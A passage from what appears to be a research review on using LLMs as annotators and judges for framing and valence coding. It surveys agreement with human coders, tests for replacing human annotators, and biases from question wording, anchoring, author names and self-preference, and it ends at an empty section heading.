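On average, the LLM agreed with the first expert more than the second expert did, as measured by kappa. This shows that a low kappa for an LLM coder can reflect a code that is hard to apply. It doesn't show that an LLM beats a trained team, because the samples differ and the experts coded only one round, without reconciling their labels. The LLM's agreement with the first expert was lowest on claim outcome, while the two experts' agreement was lowest on evidential support and only slightly higher on claim outcome.

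Claim outcome is the layer most like the hedging codes, because a coder must decide whether a reply softened a claim or only restated it politely. Most of the disagreement was about degree. When Alnasser and colleagues merged "maintained" with "modified", and "abandoned" with "replaced", kappa rose to 0.67 both for the LLM and for the two experts.

When both experts chose the same label for a reply, the LLM matched it in 84% to 96% of cases for the other layers but in only 44.9% for claim outcome. This is odd, because cases on which people agree are usually easier, and the LLM had matched the first expert on 70.9% of the full sample. The 100 replies may have been an unusual subset. Merging the labels raised the match to 85.2%, so the LLM could mostly tell whether a model had kept its claim, but not how far the model had softened it.

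Coders have similar trouble with the boundary between neutral and positive. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of news about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, two people labelled 153 items. Their kappa was 0.37 for positive, neutral and negative sentiment, mainly because they disagreed about whether headlines on the response to the outbreak were neutral or positive. It was 0.78 with only two categories. The LLM's kappa of 0.75 is for the two-category version, so the study doesn't establish whether the LLM could tell neutral from positive. That boundary matters a great deal for wording valence, since the choice between 0 and +1 is often between a plain restatement and a slight softening.

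In the same study, coders labeled each item's stance, such as blame or reassurance. The kappa between the two human coders was only 0.48, and a third analyst settled all 67 disagreements by applying the codebook's decision rules. The LLM's kappa against the settled labels was 0.89. An LLM seems able to follow explicit rules more consistently than two people working separately, although this one still missed about 17% of the items labeled as blame.

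### Matching people who disagree

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* argues that LLMs have already caught up with human coders. Three doctoral students in political science and 13 LLMs coded the same 100 texts from each of 14 published studies, using one yes-or-no code per study. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

On the seven codes with higher human agreement, the students' average alpha with each other was 0.61. The LLMs' average alphas with the students ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest model. On the other seven codes, the students' average fell to 0.28, and the LLMs' averages fell to a range of 0.29 to 0.44.

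People and models also had trouble with the same texts. The researchers set one student's labels aside and sorted the texts by whether the other two students agreed. On the more reliable codes, the LLMs matched the third student on about 89% of the texts where the other two agreed, and on 66% of the texts where they did not. The LLMs also disagreed more with each other on the disputed texts. The researchers argue that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and codebooks, so a mismatch with a human label is not necessarily the model's error.

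The students had no training, practice round or discussion. The researchers omitted these on purpose because discussion would have given the students information that the LLMs lacked, but they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. "Equivalent to a human coder" therefore means equivalent to an untrained one, and untrained coders can be very unreliable. For emotive rhetoric, the code closest to emotional wording, the students' alpha was −0.022. They agreed on 53% of the texts, about as often as expected by chance, so an LLM that only matched their performance would be useless for coding.

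A partial check with specialists supports the claim that some texts are hard for everyone. Five political scientists coded 20 texts each from two of the studies. The LLMs had agreed on half of these texts and disagreed on the other half. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second. Expertise did not resolve the difficult cases, though the specialists had no chance to discuss them.

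In one study, the students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 after the researchers rewrote the codebook with explicit rules for what to include and how to treat mixed cases. Several LLMs reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students. Two of the smallest models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse, perhaps because the longer rules were too complicated for them. A small model such as Qwen3-8B may have the same problem with a detailed valence codebook, so researchers should retest it after each revision.

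In *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, Hudde and Taflinger (2026) compared how well LLMs and student assistants code survey answers. They asked 1,419 young Americans why they would or would not date a supporter of the other political party. The two researchers developed 15 codes, and the labels they agreed on for every answer served as the benchmark. Two master's students and eight LLMs then applied the codes using the same written instructions, which were about two pages long.

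The students reached kappas of 0.65 and 0.66 with the benchmark and 0.60 with each other. The best LLM, Claude 4.5 Opus, reached 0.72 with the benchmark, while GPT-5 nano and Mistral Small 4 did considerably worse than the students. All the LLMs except GPT-5 nano improved when the researchers added 200 coded answers to the instructions. The gains were largest for answers that at least one student had coded differently from the benchmark. Examples may teach an LLM where the researchers draw the line between codes, as discussion does for people. But the students never received those 200 examples and might have improved too.

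Hudde and Taflinger also tested whether coding errors changed a substantive result. In an experiment within the same survey, respondents rated dating profiles, and the researchers used the coded answers to predict how much a political mismatch would put each respondent off. The estimates were almost identical whether the researchers, the students or a mid-range LLM had coded the answers. This is encouraging for studies that compare broad groups such as "willing" and "unwilling", but those groups are much further apart than a plain sentence and a slightly favourable one.

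An LLM coder may code the same answers differently on a second run. GPT-5.2 gave the same codes in only 92% to 94% of cases when the researchers reran it. The figure was above 99% for the Claude and Mistral models, whose randomness the researchers could mostly turn off. Repeating a run is an easy way to find unstable labels, but it doesn't show whether the stable ones are correct.

### When the benchmark is another model

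The highest agreement figures come from a study with no human coders in the usual sense. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduced ContentBench, a test in which models sort short posts about academic research into sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, neutral questions and statements about procedure. The ten best of 59 low-cost models agreed with the reference labels on 97% to 99.8% of the posts.

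GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the 1,000 posts. Those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 then labelled each post, and Haman kept only those that all three labelled the same way. He read all the final labels to catch obvious mistakes, but points out that this doesn't replace a test of agreement between human coders. The result therefore measures how well cheap models reproduce the labels that expensive models agree on. The test excluded borderline posts, where trained coders would be most useful.

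The results for each label are more informative for valence coding. Half of the 1,000 posts are divided equally among the five labels. In this half, the 59 models correctly identified an average of 93% to 96% of the posts for each of four labels, but only 52% of the sarcastic criticism. In one sarcastic post, the writer is "genuinely thrilled" by a study and praises its robustness, while mentioning that the result disappears without one participant. Twelve models recognised the sarcasm, and the other 47 labelled the post sincere praise.

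Chatbots probably answer few medical questions sarcastically, so this failure may rarely matter in itself. But a coder that relies on words like "thrilled" and "robustness" may also label "Emergency safety net" as positive because the words are pleasant, even though the underlying fact is an exclusion. The better models do not seem to have this problem with sarcasm. The remaining 500 posts in ContentBench are all sarcastic, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had misclassified every one. Several recent models identified all 500, while the small Llama 3.2 3B identified 4%.

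### A test for replacing human coders

None of these kappas answers the practical question of whether researchers may use an LLM in place of another person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned it into a statistical test. It requires at least three human coders and between 50 and 100 texts, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one coder. For each text, calculate the share of the remaining coders who chose the same label as the LLM, and the share who chose the same label as the coder left out.
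2. Give the LLM a win if its share is at least as high as the coder's, and give the coder a win if the coder's share is at least as high as the LLM's. A tie counts as a win for both.
3. Calculate the LLM's winning share of texts, ρ_LLM, and the coder's, ρ_human. The LLM beats this coder if ρ_LLM is significantly greater than ρ_human − ε, where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of LLM labels.
4. Repeat for every coder, correcting for the number of tests. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of them.

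Suppose three people code the wording of a sentence as +1, +1 and 0, and the LLM codes it as +1. When the third person is left out, the LLM matches both of the others and the third person matches neither, so the LLM wins. When the first person is left out, the LLM and that person each match one of the other two, so they tie.

Suppose that, over 100 sentences, the LLM is closer to the other coders on eight, the person left out is closer on 12, and they tie on 80. Then ρ_LLM is 0.88 and ρ_human is 0.92. The LLM's deficit of 0.04 is smaller than an allowance of 0.10, but not significantly (t = −1.34, p = 0.09), so the LLM doesn't beat this coder. With an allowance of 0.15, the deficit is significantly smaller (t = −2.46, p = 0.008), and the LLM does beat the coder. Researchers should therefore choose the allowance before they see the labels.

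Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs and four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination passed. This count is generous, since most researchers use one model and one prompt.

A successor has produced less favourable results. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed the requirement that the same people label every text, which rules out many datasets. Their test repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each text, swaps one of them for the LLM's label, and compares the panel's agreement before and after. With R_human as the alpha of the all-human panel and R_mixed as the alpha after the swap, the LLM passes if

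R_mixed − R_human + 0.1 × (1 − R_human)

is positive in at least 95% of the draws. The last term lets disagreement rise by up to a tenth, and its size changes for larger or smaller panels. Among 201 pairs of an LLM and a dataset, 71 passed (35%). When Omar and colleagues chose the best prompt for each pair, 95 passed (47%). The outcome depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one code says little about another.

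Neither test can make up for a code that people apply inconsistently. The newer test allows an LLM to reduce agreement by more when human agreement is lower. For example, the FRAMEBENCH-HPS ratings of risk presentation had an alpha of 0.572, and an LLM could lower it to about 0.53 and still be acceptable. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, which would exclude the ratings of emotive rhetoric.

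The tests also don't measure the direction of errors. In the example with 100 sentences, the LLM lost to the human coder on 12. The result would be the same whether all 12 of its labels were too favourable or half were too favourable and half too unfavourable. An LLM coder can therefore pass and still bias the average score that a study reports. Researchers should also publish the full confusion matrix, as Giannouris and colleagues did.

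### Which codes can an LLM handle?

LLM coders do well when the answer is visible in the text. They can match a fact to a sentence, spot an apology and decide whether an article is about a given subject, with kappas between 0.80 and 0.94. The codes for order, omission and space depend on matching facts and then counting, so an LLM can probably do most of that work too.

LLMs should also be able to code gain and loss wording, because the codebook can specify the complement of each statement. The closest evidence is *Multi-element Persuasion in Social Media Health Communication* (2026), in which GPT-5 coded health posts as gain-framed, loss-framed or unframed, and also coded their source, type of appeal and evidence. On a sample of 1,000 posts, its labels had a kappa of 0.78 with those of two trained graduate coders. That figure combines all four codes, so agreement on gain and loss alone could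 be considerably better or worse.

LLM coders are less dependable on judgments of degree. Qwen3-8B separated favourable from unfavourable wording fairly well but tended to code wording as too favourable, and Llama 3.3 70B often failed to distinguish softened claims from unchanged ones. Newer models would probably do better, but nobody has published a comparable audit of them for the wording of free-form answers. Until someone does, people need to check an LLM's codes for wording and hedging on every new set of answers.

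The human benchmark was often weak as well.

| Study | Who supplied the benchmark | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Giannouris and colleagues | the researchers, with one set of labels | none reported |
| Kunjar and colleagues | one of two researchers who wrote the codebook | discussion of disagreements, then recoding |
| Alnasser and colleagues | one expert, with a second for 100 replies | none reported; a single round |
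| *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* | three doctoral students | none, on purpose |
| Hudde and Taflinger | two researchers who wrote the codes | repeated discussion until they agreed |
| Haman | three LLMs, with a check by the researcher | not applicable |
| *Multi-element Persuasion in Social Media Health Communication* | two graduate coders | trained |

Only the last of these describes its benchmark coders as trained, and it concerns social media posts. No one has yet compared an LLM coder with a trained human team on the valence of models' own answers.

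## Do LLM coders bring framing biases of their own?

The number of disagreements between an LLM coder and a person doesn't show what caused them. In *JANUS*, Qwen3-8B tended to code wording as more favourable than the human auditor did, but the audit can't show whether this was due to the prompt, the sentences or something else in the input.

Framing can bias an LLM coder's labels in three ways. The coding question may favour one answer, so that a coder says "yes" both to "Is this wording favourable?" and to "Is this wording not favourable?" The wording of the text may change a label that should depend only on the facts. The coder may react to side information, such as the name of the company whose model wrote the answer. Researchers can usually remove side information, but they can't remove the question or the text, so they have to measure how much those two affect the labels.

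### The wording of the coding question

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 LLM judges about the same texts in two opposite forms, such as "Is this text toxic?" and "Is this text non-toxic?" A consistent judge answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other. The judges assessed whether an answer was truthful, whether a response gave usable help with a prohibited goal, whether a text was toxic, and whether a sentence was grammatical. The prohibited-goal task had 300 texts, and the others had 1,000 each.

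| Judge | Contradictory answers | Lean towards "yes" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.0% | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47.7% | +0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.7% | −2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.4% | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 8.2% | +1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | −0.6 |
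| o4-mini | 7.6% | −0.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −1.4 |

The middle column is the share of texts on which a judge gave the same answer to both forms, averaged over the four tasks. Even the best judge gave conflicting answers on more than 5% of texts. Random variation explains little of this, because when Hwang and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini the same question three times, its answers differed in only 0.8% of cases.

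The last column is the share of "yes" answers across both forms, minus 50%. A consistent pair of answers contains one "yes" and one "no", so only the contradictions contribute:

lean = (b − n) / 2,

where b is the share of texts with "yes" to both forms and n is the share with "no" to both. The Llama models lean towards agreement and the OpenAI models towards rejection, while the Qwen models are split. (The lean of Llama 3.2 1B is too small to distinguish from zero.)

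Even a small lean affects a count. The share of texts a judge calls toxic when asked directly, minus the share implied by its answers to the reversed question, is b − n, or twice the lean. For Llama 3.3 70B, this difference is almost 5 points in favour of the property named in the question, so two teams using it on the same texts could publish toxicity rates that far apart because one asked about toxicity and the other about its absence. With Qwen 2.5 3B, their rates would differ by 36 points in the opposite direction.

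Researchers need both columns because a judge can favor neither "yes" nor "no" overall and still be unusable. Llama 3.2 1B gave contradictory answers on two-thirds of the texts, but it answered "yes" to both forms about as often as it answered "no" to both.

The direction of the bias also depends on the task. After adjustment for each judge's overall lean, judges leaned more toward agreeing on questions about grammar and toxicity, and more toward rejecting on questions about truthfulness and prohibited help. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 4% of the grammar questions but 71% of the toxicity questions. A researcher therefore can't measure a judge's lean on one code and use it to correct another.

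Other evidence also points to variation between models and questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a test by Braun with 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts, in which LLMs leaned towards "no" in English. It also warns that average accuracy can hide such a lean. A coder that is right about 95% of the plain sentences and 55% of the favourable ones averages 75%, which may look tolerable, but it would be unreliable for counting favourable sentences. Reporting the lower of the two figures avoids hiding this weakness.

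A coder's explanation of its label is weak evidence that the label is right. In one case, GPT-5 judged a response to a request for help designing a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. It answered "yes" both when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance and when asked whether the response avoided it. GPT-5 justified the first answer by listing specific design elements and the second by saying the description was too general. Either explanation would look reasonable to a researcher who saw only that one.

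#### Opposite questions for valence codes

None of the four tasks involved the valence of a frame, and valence questions need some care to reverse. Plain wording is neither favourable nor unfavourable, so a consistent coder can answer "no" both when asked whether a frame is favourable and when asked whether it is unfavourable. Only "yes" to both is a contradiction. A better method for a three-way code is to reverse the scale, so that +1 means the wording makes the treatment look better than a plain statement would in one prompt, and worse in the other. The +1s and −1s should then swap, while the zeros stay the same.

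The coding prompt in *JANUS* is a good candidate for this test. Its opening describes the coder as "judging goal-directed framing", which implies that there is some to find. The coder then chooses whether the sentence makes the institution's goal appear more favourable, less favourable or neither, with the options listed in that order. The opening or the order of the options could push the coder towards scoring a plain sentence +1. The manual audit covered only this version of the prompt, so it is unknown whether different wording would have reduced Qwen3-8B's lean.

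#### Prompts that mean the same thing

Rewording a coding prompt without reversing it can also change the results. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared two prompts with the same meaning for choosing the better of two responses. One addressed the model as an impartial judge, and the other asked it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator and gave it step-by-step instructions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared the responses to ten questions, 20 times per prompt. The majority choice changed with the prompt in five of the 20 combinations of model and question.

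That 25% is a rough estimate, because even if the 20 combinations were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Yagubyan also chose pairs of responses that were close in quality, and the judges were inconsistent on such pairs even with a fixed prompt. In the main experiment, with 29 questions, an average of 13.6% of the repeated choices differed from the majority. Some of the five changes may therefore be noise. Still, many valence judgements are just as close, since a plain sentence and a slightly softened one differ by only a word or two.

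Hwang and colleagues didn't test a remedy. The most direct one is to ask the question both ways in separate prompts, keep the labels that agree and have a person code the rest. With a judge like GPT-5, the person would code about 6% of the texts. Repeating one version of the question is not a substitute, because a judge biased towards "yes" will have the same bias every time.

### The wording of the text

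Some codes should change with the wording. If "only 20 in 100 patients have nausea" becomes "as many as 20 in 100 patients have nausea", the wording code has to change, but the coder should still find the same fact. If the codebook asks how serious the side effect is, that rating should also stay the same.

#### Headlines about the same event

*Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested ratings of this second kind with Chinese news headlines. Zhou and Zhang wrote five headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events: a neutral one, one with a negative verb, one with emotional wording and an approximate number, a positive one, and one in the passive voice. Four Chinese models (DeepSeek-v4-flash, MiMo-v2.5-pro, Dots3-note-preview and LongCat-2.0) rated how severe the event was and how misleading the headline was, both on 1-to-5 scales.

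Although every version described the same event, the emotional headlines raised its severity rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points compared with the neutral ones, and the positive headlines lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52 points. When the models also received the body of the article, this bias in severity fell by between 54% (MiMo) and 80% (Dots), but no model eliminated it.

The ratings of misleadingness are harder to interpret, because a headline with a loaded verb may really be more misleading. Headlines with a negative verb scored between 0.33 (LongCat) and 1.06 (DeepSeek) points higher than neutral ones. In a reference study, 20 people rated the neutral and negative headlines for the real events, and their ratings differed by 0.76 points, which is within the models' range. Zhou and Zhang report no such comparison for severity, so their study doesn't show whether the models were more easily swayed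 than people.

The emotional headlines also replaced an exact number with an approximate one, so they differed in more than tone. The averages for each model have no confidence intervals, so the differences between models may not be reliable.

The result supports coding fact valence from a plain list of facts before any model writes an answer, as Giannouris and colleagues did. A coder that judges a side effect's severity from the answer will probably rate it as milder when the answer describes it gently. The softened wording would then count in both the wording code and the fact code. The effect of the article body also suggests that a coder should receive the plain fact alongside the sentence it is labelling.

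#### Hedged answers

In 2024, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* measured how heavily LLM judges marked down hedged answers, using 2,000 answers to factual questions. Each answer had one version with no marker of certainty, one with a booster and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". The judges received a reference answer and had to decide whether each version was correct, which did not depend on the marker. The table gives the share of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge accepted.

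| Judge | No marker | Booster | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the correct answers when they contained a hedge. The share of incorrect answers it rejected also rose, from 46.8% to 87.2%, so the hedge mainly made it more likely to reject any answer, correct or not.

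Hedges barely affected human judges, whose accuracy on a mixed sample of 100 correct and incorrect answers was 87.3% without markers and 87.0% with hedges. Across GPT-4's correct and incorrect answers, combined in the same way, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from about 87.5% to 53.9%.

These five judges are now old, and GPT-4-turbo showed no such penalty even then, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current model would do. The possible error is still worth checking for, because it would mix two codes that should be separate. Suppose a coder that tends to overlook hedged statements has to decide whether an answer mentions liver damage. It could read "the drug may damage the liver" and code the risk as omitted. A model that hedges risks more than benefits would then get a worse selection score even if it had left nothing out.

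#### Statements with good and bad parts

People react to wording too, so in some cases the right question is whether an LLM coder reacts as they do. *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky, 2025) compares their reactions to 1,000 statements from Amazon reviews, each of which GPT-4 had extended with a clause of the opposite sentiment. Five crowdworkers and 11 LLMs labelled every extended statement.

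The added clauses contain new information, so the original and extended statements are not equivalence frames, and a coder who changes the label hasn't necessarily made a mistake. In one example, a reviewer says they can't complain given the price, and the new clause adds that the quality is poor. Four of the five crowdworkers labelled the result negative, which seems reasonable. The experiment measures how coders weigh good and bad points against each other.

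Positive clauses had the stronger effect on people and on every model except GPT-4o, but the models' labels matched people's only moderately on individual statements. The correlation was 0.52 for GPT-3.5, 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5-mini, and it was generally higher for the models from other companies. A correlation of 0.61 means GPT-5-mini's labels account for about 37% of the variation in people's labels. Part of the remaining variation is noise, since each statement had only five human labels.

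Lior and colleagues also examined statements that all five people labeled the same way and GPT-5-mini labeled the opposite way, and found two kinds. When a reviewer expressed strong enthusiasm and then a small complaint, as in "I love it! But it's too expensive", people called the statement positive and GPT-5-mini called it negative. When a statement described something terrible and then how it might help someone grow, people often called the statement positive, and GPT-5-mini again called it negative.

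The model's label was therefore the more negative one in both kinds of disagreement. If the same pattern holds for medical answers, GPT-5-mini would rate a mixture of benefits and risks as more negative than readers do. Qwen3-8B leaned the other way on wording in *JANUS*, so researchers can't apply a single correction that assumes LLM coders are generally too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The study also had another model paraphrase the extended statements without changing their content, which should have left the labels unchanged. A little over 70% of the positive and negative labels stayed the same, and the rest became neutral or switched to the opposite sentiment. These statements were ambiguous by design, so labels would probably change less often for ordinary sentences. But an answer that mixes benefits and risks is ambiguous in much the same way, which is another reason to code individual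 facts rather than give the whole answer a single label.

Style matters in other tasks as well. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that the inconsistency of LLM judges depended heavily on the language and style of the response. LLM judges also seem to follow length too closely. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), their ratings of a response's verbosity correlated with its actual length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. The human raters evidently considered something other than length, perhaps whether the extra words were useful. If asked which side of a question an answer "emphasises", an LLM coder may similarly report the side with more words. It is better to count words with a program and use the coder only for judgements that counting can't make.

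### Side information

An LLM coder's input often contains more than the text and the codebook. Researchers may include the name of the model that wrote the answer, the prompt it responded to, or an earlier coder's label. Any of these could change the label the LLM assigns.

#### The author's name

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested how a stated author affects LLMs' ratings of a text. Four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 controversial topics. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement, from 0% to 100%, under ten conditions. One condition gave no author. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed LLM, or to one of the four models. Each statement's text was the same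 in every condition, and the attribution was often false.

With no author named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. It fell in all four models when the author was described as "a person from China". Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall fall, at 6.2 points. On politics and international relations, its agreement fell by 24.4 points, Grok 2's by 14.2 and o3-mini's by 2.6, while Mistral's change was not statistically significant.

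In one case, Deepseek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle, which made the author's identity part of what it was rating.

The effect also changed direction with the topic. On the war in Gaza, Deepseek Reasoner agreed slightly more (1.2 points) with statements attributed to a Chinese person. Researchers therefore can't correct for a source label by subtracting a fixed amount.

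Coding wording is different from agreeing with an opinion, and a strict codebook may leave less room for such effects. But there is no harm in removing the author's name. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of how AI companions use memory, is an example of good practice. Its judges didn't know which model had generated a response or which condition it came from, and the responses appeared equally often in first and second place.

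#### An earlier score or label

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an earlier score influences a new one. Eight LLM judges rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they received only the task, the text and the scoring rules. In another, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew that score at random from below 4, so it contained no information about the text's quality.

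The extra information lowered the average rating for seven of the eight judges. It fell by 0.71 points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. These figures measure the effect of the whole block of extra information, not of the prior score alone. Because every prior score was low, the experiment can't show whether a high one would raise ratings by the same amount.

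A second experiment is closer to valence coding because it used categories. A company's compliance system had sorted marketing messages into three classes, and people had supplied the correct labels. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify 219 of the messages twice, once without an earlier label and once with a wrong one. With the wrong label, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to that label on 17 (10.2%) of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without an earlier label.

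The original system had misclassified another 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it coded them from scratch, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the original mistake. This is a problem for any procedure in which one model reviews another's labels. It may be one reason Kunjar and colleagues gained so little from having a model check the frame labels in their mpox study.

A warning to disregard the earlier evaluation had mixed results. With the warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included a wrong label. The warning didn't help when GPT-4.1 rated a summary from 0 to 5. The extra information lowered the rating by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Instructing the model to analyse each criterion before scoring increased the drop to 0.63 points. The rating test used only one text, so neither of its results can be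 treated as a general rule.

Leaving earlier labels out of the prompt is safer. Asking a model to code 20 sentences in a row in one prompt raises the same problem, because each label it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. The wording coder in *JANUS* received one sentence and one fact at a time, which avoids this.

That coder did receive two other pieces of side information, the valence of the fact and the institution's goal. It needs the goal to assign a score, but it doesn't need the valence label in most cases, and labeling a fact "negative" may prompt it to look for softening. Researchers could check for this bias by coding a sample of sentences again without the label.

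### Does a coder favour its own family?

A study may use a model to code answers from the same model or a closely related one. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that the known biases of LLM judges include preferring their own outputs, longer answers, and answers in a certain position. Hiding the author's name doesn't necessarily prevent self-preference, because a model may respond to the style of its own writing.

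In valence coding, a Qwen coder could show such a bias without appearing to prefer Qwen's answers. It might treat Qwen's habitual phrases as neutral because it would state the fact the same way, and so understate how much Qwen models slant their answers relative to other companies' models.

Giannouris and colleagues tested their coder, Qwen3-8B, for framing bias because it was also one of the models they were studying. They had Llama-3.1-70B recode the wording of all 5,129 matches between sentences and facts in the summaries by Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

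| Summaries written by | Wording shift, Qwen coder | Wording shift, Llama coder | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.294 | 0.109 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.234 | 0.315 | 0.081 |

If each coder were lenient towards its own family, switching from the Qwen coder to the Llama coder would raise the shift for the Qwen summaries and lower it, or raise it less, for the Llama summaries. The shift did rise slightly more for the Qwen summaries, but the difference between the two increases was only 0.029 (95% interval −0.039 to 0.096), so there is no clear sign of a family bias. The test can't rule one out either, because the top of the interval is about half as large as the original shift for Qwen3-8B.

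Both shifts were larger under the Llama coder, by 59% for the Qwen summaries and 35% for the Llama summaries. Under either coder, the two models' shifts differ by no more than 0.05, so the choice of coder affected the estimates more than the choice of model that wrote the summaries. A constant lean in a coder's ratings cancels out of a shift, so the coders must differ in how readily they react to slanted wording. Nobody knows which coder is closer to a trained person, because the hand audit covered only Qwen3-8B.

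The result also applies only to these two families. *Before Bringing It Up* similarly notes that earlier research on self-preference does not establish that any two models from the same company will share the bias.

A swap also can't reveal a bias that both coders share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found what seems to be a shared bias among LLM judges. Their ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match how the model described itself, while human ratings of the same responses did not. Averaging ratings from several LLM judges doesn't remove a bias they share, so agreement among LLM coders can't replace a comparison with people.

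### A direct test with mirrored pairs

Researchers can test a coder directly by giving it mirrored pairs, which state the same facts and differ only in frame. A good coder would reverse some codes between the two versions and keep others the same, as the table shows.

| Change | Gain or loss code | Wording code | Fact valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20 in 100 patients have nausea" becomes "80 in 100 patients have no nausea" | reverses | holds (plain) | holds |
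| "Only 20 in 100 patients have nausea" becomes "As many as 20 in 100 patients have nausea" | holds (loss) | reverses | holds |
| The prompt reverses the scale, and the researcher converts the labels back | holds | holds | holds |
| The prompt names a different author | holds | holds | holds |

Two numbers summarise the results for the wording code. Let c₊ be the coder's label for the favourable version of a pair and c₋ its label for the unfavourable version. Then

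lean = average of (c₊ + c₋) / 2

sensitivity = average of (c₊ − c₋) / 2.

A perfect coder labels every favourable version +1 and every unfavourable version −1, so its lean is 0 and its sensitivity is 1.

Suppose a coder labels all 100 favourable versions correctly but gives 30 of the 100 unfavourable versions a 0. Its average labels are 1 and −0.7, so its lean is 0.15 and its sensitivity is 0.85. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval for the lean is roughly 0.10 to 0.20, which is narrow enough to detect a bias of the size the *JANUS* audit suggests.

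Another coder might label half of the favourable versions and half of the unfavourable ones 0, and label the rest correctly. Its lean would be 0 because it favours neither side, but its sensitivity would be only 0.5 because it misses half of the slanted wording. A test for lean alone would not detect this problem, and differences in sensitivity are probably why the Qwen and Llama coders produced such different shifts.

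Reversing the scale helps to find the source of a lean. A coder may have a habit of choosing +1 whatever it stands for, or it may read texts too favourably. When the researcher converts the reversed labels back, a lean caused by the habit changes direction, while one caused by the reading stays the same. Suppose the lean is 0.20 on the original scale and 0.04 on the reversed one after conversion. The average, 0.12, comes from how the coder reads the text, and half of the difference, 0.08, comes from its habit of choosing +1. Rewriting the prompt may reduce the part caused by the habit.

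The test needs a few precautions:

- Trained people should code the same pairs. "Only" may be a stronger signal than "as many as", in which case even a careful person would show a small lean, and the researcher should subtract it from the LLM's.
- The coder should label each version in a separate prompt. If it sees both, it can infer that one is meant to be favourable and the other unfavourable.
- The pairs should include subtle wording from real answers, such as "manageable costs". A coder could pass a test made of "only" and "as many as" just by recognising those words.
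- The test should also include plain sentences about good and bad facts, for which the correct wording code is always 0.

The published studies each cover part of this test, but none reversed both the text and the question for a valence code. Hwang and colleagues reversed the question, but for toxicity, grammar and other codes unrelated to frames. Zhou and Zhang varied the wording of headlines about the same event but didn't reverse the rating scale. Giannouris and colleagues used a valence code but checked their coder with an audit and a change of judge instead of mirrored pairs.

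The test would be small. With 100 pairs and two versions of the scale, a coder would have to supply 400 labels, about a tenth of the number of summaries in *JANUS*. The 240 scenarios by Zhang and colleagues already provide much of the material for testing gain and loss codes.

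## How do labels become a claim about a model or a stage of its training?

Suppose coders label 60% of a model's outcome statements as gain frames. Researchers need a baseline to compare that figure with, and they need to know that the coders' errors didn't produce the difference, before they can conclude that the model prefers gain frames, let alone that its training gave it the preference.

### Four baselines

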